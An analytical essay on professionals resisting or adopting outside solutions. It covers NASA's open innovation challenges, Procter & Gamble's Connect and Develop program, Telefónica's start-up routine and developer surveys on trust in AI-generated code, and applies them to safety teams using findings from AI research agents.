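### How Lifshitz-Assaf studied the researchers

Lifshitz-Assaf spent about one week every two months at the directorate for two years and joined meetings remotely in between. She collected data on 98 professionals in 28 units, most of them scientists, engineers and doctors. Her 104 interviews covered their everyday work as well as the challenges. She also read 94 project documents and about 150 internal emails about the initiative.

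The documents let her check whether a project had used outside solutions. Several researchers who at first seemed to have adopted open innovation had used none of them. A questionnaire would probably have counted these researchers as open to outside knowledge.

### Two reactions to the same results

After the first results, managers held a workshop to choose new problems to post. The manager leading the initiative said the researchers' reaction was "You want me to tell you what I can't solve?" One leading scientist called open innovation a slap in the face. Colleagues with similar training, sometimes from the same lab, were enthusiastic.

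The managers then met the lead researchers one at a time and heard mostly about procurement, legal and technical obstacles. They removed these obstacles, but the resistance continued, which suggests that the obstacles were not its main cause. When Lifshitz-Assaf asked about open innovation, many researchers answered by saying why they had joined NASA. They had come to solve hard problems, some for less pay than they could have earned elsewhere, and now outsiders would solve them. She concluded that the challenges threatened their professional identity. Hannen and colleagues cite the case as an example of not-invented-here resistance that protects a person's self-image.

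Davis and colleagues describe more practical worries among the project leaders who heard the results in January 2011. Many feared that NASA would outsource their jobs, and others did not know when to use the new methods. Davis and colleagues call the fear of outsourcing mistaken, but it was understandable because the directorate had lost staff after the 2005 budget cut. Fear for her job or hurt professional pride could lead a researcher to keep her important problems to herself, and interviews cannot fully separate the two motives.

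Over the next two years, Lifshitz-Assaf identified four reactions:

| Reaction | Share of the 98 | Problems they opened to outsiders | What they did with outside solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the whole research process | 13% | Their most important ones, often with data and software | Tested them and used the suitable ones in place of in-house development |
| Opened parts of the process | 30% | Important ones, often before any in-house work | Tested them and combined them with in-house work |
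| Pretended to open up | 22% | Minor ones | Set them aside untested |
| Openly refused | 11% | None | Set them aside untested |

The challenges hardly affected the rest. Two-thirds of those who blocked outside solutions appeared to cooperate, so managers who looked only for open opposition would have missed most of the resistance.

### How researchers kept solutions out

Researchers who pretended to open up took part in challenges but chose unimportant problems and shared as little information as they could. They kept the solutions they received apart from what they considered their real work. One lead scientist could not find a solution he had received or remember where he had put it. In another lab, the lead scientists had received relevant solutions, but other members had never heard of open innovation. Overload may explain some of this. A lead scientist said his group had quickly picked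 a problem and gone back to the 12 other things it was working on.

Researchers who openly refused stayed away from meetings and discouraged colleagues from going. They dismissed the solar forecast as something that could only happen in heliophysics, the study of the sun's effects on the solar system. One lead scientist, who had evaluated six or seven proposals, argued in meetings that sorting through them would take too many resources, like looking for a needle in a haystack. He told an interviewer he worried that managers would eventually want every problem shared openly.

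### How problem solvers became solution seekers

Other researchers saw the results and asked why the method mattered if it worked. They argued that their purpose was to make discoveries and get astronauts safely into space, and that solving each problem themselves was only one way to do that. During a tense meeting about the next challenge, a respected lead scientist told her colleagues that they were "solution seekers" and should not care whether a solution came from the lab, a partner or the public. Many of them began using the term for themselves.

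These researchers then changed how they worked. Some posted a problem publicly and began in-house development only if they received no suitable solution. Others published their data or shared their project notes on a public wiki. A few left their units to work on open projects full time. These changes required new skills, such as describing a problem so that outsiders could understand it and fitting outsiders' solutions into a larger system. As researchers acquired these skills, the new role came to feel more legitimate.

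Stories about success changed too. In 2012 the International Space Station urgently needed a device to monitor astronauts' health. The engineer responsible spent a weekend searching online and found a doctor on YouTube who had built one in his garage. She had it shipped, tested it and found it suitable. Her colleagues, who had previously celebrated people who invented things, praised her for finding it.

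Solution seekers did not accept every solution. One engineer turned down a device as a neat gadget that did not meet her technical need, but wanted another because it did. She judged the devices by their usefulness, as an unbiased researcher would.

### Workshops, a guide and awards

Managers responded with more workshops, lectures and briefings. They also built the Solution Mechanism Guide because staff had asked when to use each method. Users of this online tool answer questions about a project and get suggestions for suitable approaches, such as a grant, a contract or a public challenge. In early tests in 2013, 78% of users said much of the information was new to them, and 62% thought they would probably use the guide at work. These figures don't measure whether users later used more outside solutions.

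Lifshitz-Assaf also told managers that all the attention had gone to the outside winners. The directorate began holding ceremonies for staff who had posted problems. It gave them small cash awards at first, then certificates after further budget cuts. She reports that incentives and award systems did not change during her study, so they probably do not explain why some researchers became more open to outside solutions.

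*A Study of NASA Scientists Shows How to Overcome Barriers* (Lifshitz-Assaf, Tushman and Lakhani, 2018) advises managers to present open innovation as a way to achieve the organization's mission faster, tell stories about people who find solutions, and reward them financially. The advice fits what happened at NASA, but nobody tested it there. The name "solution seeker" came from a respected colleague, and researchers might have been more suspicious of it if it had come from management.

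### What became of the solutions

The solutions appear less impressive in later accounts than in the first announcements. The table combines Davis and colleagues' account from around the end of 2014 with slides by Davis and Richard (2016) in *Accelerating Innovation*. The last problem in the table was not among the original 14.

| Problem | Prize money | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Solar forecasting | $30,000 | Many false alarms; might be useful combined with other models |
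| Compact exercise device | $20,000 | Joined the list of designs under consideration |
| Food packaging | $11,000 | The proposed graphite material broke apart too easily |
| Lunar medical kit | $24,000 | NASA built the algorithm into its medical planning model |
| Measuring pressure inside the skull | $15,000 | The inventor and partners won funding for more research, including a study in space |

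Of the three problems that NASA had counted as fully solved, only the medical kit had a solution that these accounts describe as adopted.

Davis and colleagues report that the solar model had a high percentage correct but an "equally high false alarm rate", without defining either figure. If the model raised alarms as often in quiet periods as before real events, its alarms were useless. If they mean only that most alarms were false, the model could have some value, because such events are rare. NASA particularly wanted to forecast safe periods, and a model with many false alarms might still identify some of these reliably.

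The skull pressure challenge gives some support to the worry that a few good ideas would be buried among many poor ones. It attracted 638 submissions, two of which were promising new solutions. But InnoCentive rejected 581 before they reached NASA, so NASA's staff had only 57 to review. Good screening can therefore make an open challenge manageable, although nobody checked whether InnoCentive had also rejected useful ideas.

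In 2011, at the White House's request, NASA set up a center to help other federal agencies run challenges. The center had worked with 16 agencies by October 2014. By then, NASA's internal platform had more than 13,000 registered users, but only about 700 had submitted a solution or joined a discussion. In January 2016, Davis and Richard planned to launch the Solution Mechanism Guide throughout the directorate that June.

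These outcomes make it harder to say how much harm the resistance did. Researchers who doubted the outside solutions were right about some of them, and Lifshitz-Assaf recorded whether outside knowledge entered a project but not whether it improved the project. The strongest evidence of bias is that some researchers refused to test solutions to problems they considered important. The food researchers, by contrast, tested the graphite before rejecting it.

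### Did identity cause the split?

Lifshitz-Assaf's long observation reveals a process that surveys miss, but it covers one organization. Her percentages describe 98 people at NASA, where many had chosen the job for the chance to innovate, so they don't show how common each reaction is elsewhere.

She checked whether the two camps differed in age, gender, profession, education, rank, time at NASA, patents or success in finding solutions through the challenges, but none of these explained the split. People who had moved sideways between projects, units or disciplines, however, were more likely to open up. Moving may have taught them not to tie their identity to one way of working, in which case rotating staff could help. But adaptable people may also be more willing to move, and then rotation would do little for everyone else.

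The direction of causation is also uncertain. Lifshitz-Assaf found that only researchers who rethought their role truly used outside solutions, but she judged both the rethinking and the use from many of the same meetings, interviews and documents. She also describes the two changes as reinforcing each other. A researcher might have begun calling herself a solution seeker after an outside solution helped her. An organization could test this by introducing the new role to randomly chosen teams before any solutions arrive, then comparing how many solutions those teams and the others test.

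### When AI agents propose the ideas

An AI research agent does much of what NASA's outside solvers did. The researcher still chooses the problem, checks the result and decides how to use it. If identity matters as much as Lifshitz-Assaf thinks, researchers who take the most pride in their own ideas will probably resist the agent's findings most, even when the agent is accurate and their jobs are safe. Those who see their work as reducing the risks of AI by any sound method will probably find it easier to use them.

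Lifshitz-Assaf cautions that her findings may not hold in new professions without a settled idea of expertise. Alignment research is young, and people who have always worked with agents may never come to see themselves mainly as problem solvers. A researcher who runs her own agent may also feel that she is still solving the problem, while NASA's staff could not feel that way about a stranger's solution.

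Her later research on AI points to other explanations. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The AI tools often disagreed with the radiologists without giving reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer consistently used the AI's results, after taking time to work out how the results related to their own judgments. Those assessing breast cancer or bone age either ignored the results or accepted them without much thought. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the tools' opacity rather than the radiologists' identity. Researchers can examine an AI agent's findings more closely if it supplies its code and logs, but they still need time to do so.

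Identity may still matter when professionals use AI. Ahuja, Pemer and Mastio (2026) interviewed 42 patent attorneys and specialist staff at a law firm that had introduced AI. In *AI and identity work*, they describe a fragmentation of professional identity.

Professionals can also rely too much on outside answers. Lifshitz-Assaf, now publishing as Hila Lifshitz, worked on an experiment in which 244 consultants used the language model GPT-4 on a business problem. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, report that 27% handed the whole task to the AI and changed little or nothing in its answer. The 14% who used it only for selected parts and kept control of the analysis were the most accurate. The consultants chose their own way of working, so the most accurate group may have been more skilled to begin with. The task was also an assigned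 exercise, which probably mattered less to their identity than NASA's problems did to its researchers.

Candelon and colleagues note that someone who accepts an AI's answer unread and someone who accepts it after long questioning can look the same in a company's data. NASA's pretenders were similarly hard to tell from real adopters. A safety laboratory that counts only how many agent reports its teams request or approve could miss both uncritical acceptance and pretended adoption. Records of which reports each team tested and used would help, especially if they also showed how important the reported problems were.

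## Procter and Gamble's Connect and Develop program

NASA's directorate invited outsiders to solve some of its problems but left its researchers' incentives unchanged. Procter & Gamble (P&G), the maker of Tide detergent and Pampers diapers, tried to reorganize all of its R&D around outside ideas. James Joia, a P&G manager, says the company had been insular and blames this for the slow growth that led its chief executive to resign in 2000. His successor, A.G. Lafley, wanted more than half of P&G's innovations to come from outside the company. P&G called its program for reaching this target Connect and Develop. Ed Getty, a P&G research fellow writing in December 2007, dates the program's start to 2002.

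### Scouts, briefs and screening

Larry Huston designed the program and described it in a 2006 *Harvard Business Review* article with his colleague Nabil Sakkab. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that P&G used to develop 90% of its innovations itself. It had 9,000 R&D staff, while the rest of the world had about 1.8 million people with similar education and laboratories, or 200 for each of P&G's own. The ratio doesn't measure how many useful ideas outsiders had. Few of the 1.8 million worked on detergent or diapers, and they lacked the sticky, or hard-to-transfer, information that P&G's staff had about its factories and customers.

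P&G therefore told outsiders what it needed. According to Getty, P&G's scouts, called technology entrepreneurs, met business leaders every year to agree on their top ten needs, then searched through regional hubs, a network of selected suppliers and several open networks. Workforce reported that P&G had 70 of these scouts. MarketingProfs (2006), reporting on a talk by Huston, said that P&G based one of its successes, the Mr. Clean Magic Eraser, on a product from Osaka.

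P&G described its needs in written briefs. Companies often fear that competitors will read such briefs and guess their plans. Huston said P&G sometimes put its name on a brief because that brought more useful replies, and sometimes disguised the problem. He could not think of a significant case in which a brief had revealed P&G's plans to a competitor, though a competitor would have been unlikely to tell him.

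Outsiders could also submit ideas through a website. Joia reports nearly 3,800 unsolicited submissions in one year. P&G passed about 40% of them to its businesses for further review and found about 5% to be of interest. In *P&G's Innovation Culture* (strategy+business, 2008), Lafley wrote that a small business development group had reviewed more than 1,000 outside ideas the year before, and that P&G tended to act on 5–7%. Even a company publicly asking for outside ideas turned down about 19 out of 20, so a high rejection rate is not in itself a sign of not-invented-here bias.

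### From an outside invention to a Crest toothbrush

The SpinBrush shows what P&G could gain from an outside product. John Osher and several partners developed the battery-powered toothbrush in 1999, with packaging that let shoppers try it in the store, according to a profile in Knowledge at Wharton. It cost about $5 when most electric toothbrushes cost about $50, according to the blog post *Timing was Right*. P&G bought it in 2001 for $475 million and expected it to more than double the company's toothbrush sales of $75 million a year. In its report on the deal, the trade magazine Happi quoted a claim that consumers preferred the SpinBrush two to one over the leading manual and battery-powered brushes when they considered both performance and price.

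The blog post credits the SpinBrush with $200 million in global sales and with helping Crest, P&G's toothpaste brand, regain first place in American oral care. But P&G also launched Crest Whitestrips at about that time, so the SpinBrush may deserve only part of the credit. P&G agreed to sell the American SpinBrush business in 2005 to help win antitrust approval for its purchase of Gillette, as The Rose Sheet's *P&G SpinBrush Sale Expected To Facilitate FTC Gillette Deal Approval* (2005) explains. The buyer paid $75 million plus up to $30 million more, according to Jones Day's *Procter & Gamble sells SpinBrush business for $105 million* (2009). This was less than a quarter of what P&G had paid, but P&G was selling to satisfy a regulator and had already sold the brush for several years.

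By Getty's dating, P&G bought the SpinBrush the year before Connect and Develop began, so its success is weak evidence about the scouts and briefs. P&G's staff could also look at the toothbrush's sales instead of trusting Osher's opinion of it. Huston recommended getting such evidence early by making and selling a small quantity of a product. He had learned to visit people two months after they promised to buy a product and ask for their credit card, and they would then say they did not really want it.

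### Changing attitudes and moving ideas

Huston considered the mindset inside companies the biggest obstacle. Joia quotes one P&G vice president as saying, "We invented Not invented here". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Beating 'Not Invented Here' Syndrome* reports that P&G rewarded outside and internal ideas equally, gave an award called Proudly Found Elsewhere, and rewarded fast innovation, which generally favors outside ideas.

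Equal rewards remove a reason to prefer one's own ideas, while a special award or a 50% target gives people a reason to prefer outsiders' ideas, even when the in-house idea is better. Lafley wrote that P&G also tried to ease out people who were controlling or insecure and did not want to share or learn. If attitudes improved, it may be partly because those people had left.

Other measures would have helped even if nobody had been biased. The annual needs list meant that someone in the business wanted a solution before the scouts found one. Researchers had to look for related work elsewhere in P&G, then for a solution outside the company, before they considered inventing their own. *The role of technology in the shift towards open innovation* (Dodgson, Gann and Salter, 2006) found that software tools for data mining, simulation and prototyping also supported the program.

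P&G's managers say less about who carried an idea through development after a scout found it. Lafley acknowledged that promising ideas often got left behind at that stage, usually because the right people did not talk to each other often enough.

### Testing the claimed results

P&G's own staff reported the best-known results:

| Claimed result | Source |
|---|---|
| Products with some Connect and Develop component: over 35% by 2006 and over 50% by late 2007 | Getty, 2007 |
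| New products that returned their investment: 15–20% in 2000 and 50–60% by 2008 | Lafley in strategy+business, 2008 |
| R&D spending as a share of sales: about 4.5% in the late 1990s and 2.8% in 2007 | Lafley in strategy+business, 2008 |

The first result counts any product with "some component" from the program. Another P&G figure suggests a more modest contribution. *Looking Forward* reports that in October 2010 Lafley's successor, Bob McDonald, asked the program to triple its contribution to $3 billion of annual sales growth. It was therefore contributing about $1 billion a year, a fifth of the $5 billion that Huston had said P&G needed from innovation. The two figures are from different years, and P&G may have calculated them differently.

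The success rate could have risen because P&G chose better ideas or because it took fewer risks. A new version of an established shampoo is less risky than a new kind of product. Lafley did not want the rate to go any higher, because he thought a higher rate would tempt the company to avoid risk.

P&G's R&D spending rose in dollars even though it fell as a share of sales, the third result. At the start of the decade, the company had sales of $39 billion and spent 4.5% of that, or about $1.8 billion, on R&D. In 2007 it spent $2.1 billion. The share fell because sales grew faster than spending, partly through acquisitions. Lafley put organic growth, which excludes acquisitions, at 6% a year. Eight years at that rate would have raised sales to about $62 billion, but they exceeded $80 billion.

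P&G made many other changes in these years. It sold most of its food and drink businesses, did more research on consumers and hired experienced designers from outside. It also worked with the consultancy Innosight on a "growth factory" for new businesses, which Innosight's *Meeting the Continual Growth Challenge* describes. The program had no comparison group, and Lafley gave one success rate for all new products instead of separate rates for in-house and outside ideas. Huston had left P&G to run an innovation firm, so he had a commercial interest in the program's reputation.

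### A shortage of major new products

Journalists later judged the program less favorably. Reingold and Burke (2013), in *Can Procter & Gamble CEO Bob McDonald hang on?*, wrote that it "saved money but stopped delivering blockbusters". They found that after 2006, most of P&G's growth came from acquisitions or extensions of existing brands. In 2012, a retired P&G executive complained to the board that the company had not had a major new product success in more than ten years. Reingold (2016), in *Can P&G Find Its Aim Again?*, wrote that P&G had gone a decade without creating a new brand with $1 billion in sales. Swiffer and Febreze, two of the hits associated with Lafley, came out in 1998, before he took over.

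It is unclear how far the program was responsible. Happi reported that R&D spending fell from 3% of sales in 2006 to 2.4% in 2012, and the recession hurt sales of premium products. The 2012 blog post *Did Decentralizing R&D Hurt P&G?* raises another possible cause in its title. The critics have no comparison group either, so they cannot show that P&G would have produced more major products without the program.

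One plausible explanation is that P&G got the kinds of ideas it asked for. Its existing businesses helped draw up the needs list, and Joia advised outsiders to consider extending P&G's brands, for example with a Mr. Clean mop. Outside ideas chosen this way will tend to improve or extend what a company already sells.

In 2016 P&G began to rebuild its innovation process. *Innovating how innovation works at Procter & Gamble* (2021) describes a move away from "cautious incrementalism" toward many small experiments and some riskier long-term bets. P&G kept working with outsiders, though, and in February 2026 it announced a packaging award it had won with LasX Industries.

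### Telefónica's second opinions

The Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica tried to give its business units better evidence about outside ideas. *How to Make Open Innovation Work Better?* (Chesbrough and Bez, 2026) reports that the company had invested in about 400 start-ups but found that very few of its business units worked with them. Some managers worried that a start-up might not survive another six months, and others had already committed to similar technology.

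Telefónica responded with a three-step routine. It first referred unused start-ups to competing telecommunications companies through two alliances, Go Ignite and later Alaian. It then used meetings and a shared database to track which competitors worked with the start-ups and how those projects went. For antitrust reasons, the companies told each other only whether a project had succeeded or failed overall. Finally, Telefónica passed this information to its own business units.

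The innovation staff at first hoped to embarrass the units by showing that a rival could work with a start-up they had rejected. This rarely worked. Managers responded better to evidence that the product worked at scale and that the start-up did not depend on one customer, which also made them feel safer from blame if the project failed. One unit hesitated for 18 months over a Spanish AI start-up, then signed a contract after Vodafone did.

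Chesbrough and Bez present the routine as a remedy for not-invented-here bias, which they attribute to a lack of information. But a manager who declines an unproven product and changes her mind when a competitor proves it may have had good reason to doubt it. Vodafone's contract might also have persuaded Telefónica without any formal routine.

The study is based on 27 interviews with 11 people, and 13 of the interviews were with Telefónica's director of partnerships, who had tried several ways to overcome the resistance. Only one interview was with a business unit leader, although the resistance was in the business units. Chesbrough and Bez do not report how many start-ups the units adopted before and after the routine began. Telefónica had also tried choosing more mature start-ups and involving business unit managers in the screening, either of which could have increased adoption.

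### What a safety team could copy

A safety team could easily make its own needs list. The team could agree on the problems it most wants solved, then give AI research agents briefs that describe each problem, the limits of the team's own training system and the held-out test that a solution must pass. But the list would not cover findings that nobody thought to ask for. P&G also received unsolicited ideas through its website, and Joia reports that every business unit was working on at least one of them.

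The team could also adopt P&G's rule of looking for an existing solution before developing one. It should make an exception when it wants independent confirmation that a safeguard works, because that requires repeating the work.

Researchers should get as much credit for using an agent's finding as for producing their own. They should also get credit for testing one carefully and rejecting it. A target for the share of work that comes from agents would be riskier, because teams could meet it by adopting weak findings, or by using a trivial part of an agent's work and counting that as adoption. A manager could adapt Huston's credit card test by asking a team that praises a finding to set aside staff and computing time to try it.

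Telefónica's routine could work between teams or laboratories. A second team would try an agent's method on its own models and report whether it worked, which would show whether the method carries over to new conditions. Adoption by another laboratory alone is weaker evidence, because that laboratory may not have tested the method much.

The market is the hardest part of P&G's program for a safety team to copy. Shoppers had already shown that they wanted the SpinBrush, but a safeguard's users may be satisfied with it until it fails in a rare situation. Held-out tests can only partly replace a market, because the laboratory that designs them may leave out that situation. P&G could also accept that about half of its new products would fail, because failure mostly cost money. A safety team could accept similar odds for a finding it can easily try and drop, such as a faster way to search logs,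 but not for a safeguard it will rely on in a released model.

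## Software developers and AI-generated code, 2023 to 2026

A software developer can usually try a piece of AI-generated code within minutes and delete it if it doesn't work. Developers have made this choice so often since 2023 that programming probably provides the largest record of professionals accepting or rejecting technical work by AI. In surveys, more developers used AI each year, but far fewer said in 2025 that they trusted it. The fall is smaller than it looks because different groups answered the question in different years.

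### Use and trust in the Stack Overflow surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year. From 2023 to 2025 it asked whether they currently used AI tools in their development process, and how much they trusted the accuracy of the output:

| Year | Responses to the survey | Use AI tools | Trust the output | Distrust it | Who answered the trust question |
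|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 90,000 | 44% | 42% | 27% | People using AI or planning to |
| 2024 | About 65,000 | 62% | 43% | 30% | Apparently current users only |
| 2025 | About 49,000 | 79% | 33% | 46% | Users and non-users |

Most of the 2023 figures come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023). Wright's *Developers* (2023) gives the share of developers who distrusted AI, and TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* (2023) gives the sample size.

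In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 37,302 people answered the trust question, almost exactly the number who said they used AI. Stack Overflow (2025) received 33,244 answers about trust, but only about 26,400 people said they used AI, so thousands of non-users must have answered too.

Non-users made up 21.5% of those who answered the question about use in 2025. In the extreme case where all of them distrusted AI, about 42% of users trusted it (32.7 / 78.5) and 31% distrusted it (24.2 / 78.5), almost the same as in 2024. But a quarter of the non-users planned to start using AI soon, and some of them presumably trusted it. Trust among users therefore probably fell, but by less than the ten points in the table.

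The evidence of growing distrust is stronger over the two years from 2023 to 2025. The 2023 figures cover only people who used AI or planned to, so a fair comparison excludes the 16% in 2025 who neither used it nor planned to. Even if all of them distrusted AI, about 35% of the rest did too, up from 27% in 2023.

Developers' general opinion of AI tools may not have changed between 2024 and 2025. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes a cooling, with favorable views falling from 72% to 60% and unfavorable ones rising from 6% to 20%. But the number of answers suggests that only people who used AI or planned to gave an opinion in 2024, while nearly everyone did in 2025. If everyone with no plans to use AI viewed it unfavorably in 2025, only 5% of the other respondents did, close to the 6% in 2024.

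### New questions in 2026

For the 2026 survey, Stack Overflow (2026) replaced the trust scale with a choice of statements, and 14,304 people answered:

| When developers trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

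Stack Overflow reports that trust in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, but these figures are not comparable. The 2026 figure includes everyone except those who do not trust AI for most tasks. A developer who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks therefore counts as trusting it in 2026, but might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Someone who trusts output she can easily verify may also be relying on her own check more than on the AI.

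The question about favorability changed less, and so did the answers. In 2026, 62% of those who answered had a favorable view and 22% an unfavorable one, both slightly more than the year before. Fewer than half of the survey's 30,903 respondents answered the question.

Use is also hard to compare with earlier years. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow now asks people to tick the kinds of AI tools they use at work and no longer asks whether they are developers by profession. But many developers now use AI every day. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so daily. The share using agents, which can carry out a task with little supervision, was 31% in the 2025 survey and 59% in a smaller one in April 2026.

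All these respondents chose to take part, and Our World in Data notes that regular visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. The survey may therefore increasingly miss the heaviest AI users. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, and people who have stopped visiting are unlikely to have answered.

### A different trend in Google's surveys

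Google's research program DORA, which studies how teams build software, found that trust in AI rose between 2024 and 2025. *AI and Platform Engineering Are Transforming DevOps, Finds Google's DORA Report* (Crouse, 2024) describes a survey of about 3,000 people in which 76% used AI and 39% had little or no trust in it. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that in the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, 90% used AI, 30% had little or no trust in it, and 24% trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal". The remaining 46% were in between.

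TechTarget (2025) uses another measure and reports that the share of respondents who trusted AI at least "somewhat" fell from 87.9% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. The 2024 figure cannot be right as described, because it and the 39% who had little or no trust add up to about 127%. The 87.9% may include people who trusted AI only "a little".

DORA's wording has varied as well. In one version of *Survey Questions*, DORA asked people to rate their trust in the quality of AI-generated code. In the version for a later report, it asked about AI-generated output at work, which could include emails and meeting notes. Neither Google's surveys nor Stack Overflow's are precise enough to show a change of a few points, but together they support the conclusion that use of AI grew fast and trust did not grow nearly as much.

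### How people come to use what they don't fully trust

Salva calls this combination a "trust paradox", but several ordinary processes could produce it.

One way the share of AI users who trust it can fall is that skeptics start using it later than enthusiasts. Suppose 62 of 100 developers use AI and 27 of them trust it, which is about 44%. Seventeen more then start using it, and only four of these trust it. The share of users who trust AI falls to about 39% (31 of 79), even though nobody has changed their mind.

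AI can also be worth using even if it is often wrong, provided that mistakes are cheap to find. Let w be the time a developer needs to write a piece of code herself, c the time she needs to get and check an AI's version, and p the probability that this version is good enough. If it isn't, she has lost c and still has to write the code. On average, trying the AI saves time when:

p > c / w

If writing the code takes an hour and checking the AI's version takes six minutes, trying the AI saves time on average as long as it succeeds more than one time in ten. If checking takes 45 minutes, it has to succeed more than three times in four. This calculation leaves out mistakes that the check misses, which in important code could far outweigh the time saved.

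Developers can also edit AI-generated code. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use forecasting models when they could adjust the models' output. A developer who requested code and then reworked it may consider it her own, in which case not-invented-here bias would have little effect.

Some people may use AI because they feel they have to, and use under pressure is weak evidence that they think well of the tool. Stack Overflow, commenting on the 79% of learners who wanted to improve their AI skills, says that everyone is under pressure to adopt AI or be left behind.

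Use and trust are still related. DORA found that relying on AI, trusting it and turning to it by habit are closely correlated, and combines them into one measure of adoption. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users called lack of trust a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Using AI may build trust, or people who trust AI may choose to use it more.

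### Which tasks developers give to AI

The tasks developers give AI are better evidence of their confidence in it than a rating on a scale. In the 2024 survey, 82% of AI users had it write code, but fewer than 5% used it for deployment and monitoring (releasing software to users and watching how it runs). In 2025, among people who ruled out AI for at least one task, 76% ruled it out for deployment and monitoring and 59% for committing and reviewing code, but only 29% for writing code.

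By 2026 more developers were using AI on live systems, but they were still a minority. When working with AI, 67% of developers generated code in areas they already knew and 61% looked for bugs, while 20% deployed, operated or repaired live systems. Developers can check familiar code most easily, and a mistake in it usually does no harm until someone releases the code, so these choices would make sense even for developers with no feelings about AI.

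### How much AI code gets through

Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) quotes Google as saying in 2026 that 75% of its new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers. Google's figure was about 25% in late 2024.

This growth is impressive, but the figure leaves out the code that engineers rejected, so it doesn't measure what share of AI-generated code they accept. If an AI system writes 3,000 lines, and engineers keep 300 and write another 100 themselves, AI has written 75% of the new code even though the engineers rejected 90% of its output. The figure would also be 75% if they had kept all 3,000 lines and written 1,000 themselves. Google also sells AI coding tools, so it benefits from a high number.

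Pull requests give a more direct view. Each is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which other developers review and then merge or reject. A company can count how many pull requests from agents and from people are merged, and how long each review takes.

However, the two sets of proposals would differ in more than who wrote them. An agent may get the easier tasks, or the tedious ones that nobody minds giving up. A person usually proposes fewer changes, has often discussed them with the reviewer beforehand, and can answer questions about how they fit the rest of the system. The developer who requested an agent's proposal sometimes discards it before a reviewer sees it. A fair comparison would match proposals by project, type of task and size, and record whether the code later caused a failure.

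Review time is ambiguous too. Reviewers may approve a change quickly because it is small and clear or because they did not read it, and they may take longer because they are reading carefully or because they do not want to deal with it.

A company could test for bias by giving reviewers the same code changes, some with deliberate defects, and randomly attributing each one to a colleague or an AI agent. If reviewers rejected more of the sound changes under the AI label but caught no more of the defects, the label would have biased them. If they also caught more defects, the company would have to weigh that benefit against the good code it lost.

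### Defects, checking costs or bias

Developers' complaints suggest that much of their distrust comes from experience. In the 2025 survey, 66% had run into AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", 45% found that debugging AI-generated code took more time, and 16% said it was hard to understand how or why the code worked. Only 4% had encountered no problems. Almost-right code is particularly time-consuming because it looks finished, so the developer has to read all of it to find the fault.

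Some defects come from missing local knowledge. When Stack Overflow asked in 2024 what made AI tools difficult for a company or team, 66% of respondents chose distrust of the output, 63% chose the tools' lack of context about the codebase, and 31% chose a lack of training. The missing context resembles von Hippel's sticky information, since developers know conventions and history of their codebase that an outside tool lacks. A complaint about missing context can be an excuse, but a developer can test it by giving the tool the relevant files and seeing whether the code improves.

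The people who save time by using AI-generated code may not be the ones who have to check it. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and only 28% noticed clearly less friction than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output. A leader who resists AI-generated code may therefore be objecting to extra work that her developers do not see. The drop in reported savings is harder to interpret, because people who use AI all day may lose track of how long their work would take without it.

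Some developers also seem to have distrusted AI agents they had not used. In 2025, 87% of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents, but only 31% used agents at work. Those without experience may have been prejudiced, or they may have reasoned sensibly from the mistakes of simpler AI tools and from what colleagues told them.

Among developers with at least ten years of experience, 21% highly distrusted AI output, compared with 18% of those with one to five years. Not-invented-here resistance could explain the three-point difference, but experienced developers may also notice more mistakes. The difference is too small to support either explanation.

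High acceptance is as ambiguous as low trust. Developers may accept the code because it is good. In the 2025 DORA survey, 59% of respondents reported that AI had improved the quality of their code, and over 80% that it had made them more productive. In Stack Overflow's survey, 69% of agent users agreed that agents had increased their productivity, but only 38% that agents had improved their code.

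Developers may also be accepting code they have not checked well enough. DORA found in 2025 that teams with more AI use released more software but also had more instability, meaning more of their releases caused problems. Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to weak controls, arguing that more changes lead to instability unless a team has strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback. Careless review could produce the same result, as could careful reviewers having too many changes to read.

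The survey evidence that developers distrust AI-generated code because of its defects and the time it takes to check is stronger than the evidence that they distrust it because of bias against it. This is partly because people can report bugs and wasted time but may not know that they are biased.

### Why code is easier to accept than a research conclusion

By late 2026, engineers at a company like Google could approve mostly AI-generated code, while many developers elsewhere still trusted AI only when they could check its work. These facts are compatible because software teams had ways of checking code long before AI wrote much of it. Automated tests run a program on known cases and show within minutes whether it still behaves as expected. Version control keeps every earlier state of the code, so a team can undo a bad change. Many teams also release a change to a few users and watch for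 errors before releasing it to everyone.

Tools such as automated tests check a change the same way regardless of who wrote it, so a team can accept code from a source it doubts. But tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and a program can pass all of them and still be insecure or hard to maintain. If a faulty program leaks data, restoring the old code does not undo the leak.

Alignment researchers can use the same tools for much of their work, because their experiments run in code. They will probably accept an agent's help with a data pipeline or a training script about as readily as other developers do. A conclusion, such as that a monitoring method catches most deceptive behavior, is harder to check. No existing test suite covers it, so someone has to design a held-out test, and an error may not show up until the method fails on a new model. By then, other researchers may have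 built on the conclusion, and their work can't be reverted the way a code change can.

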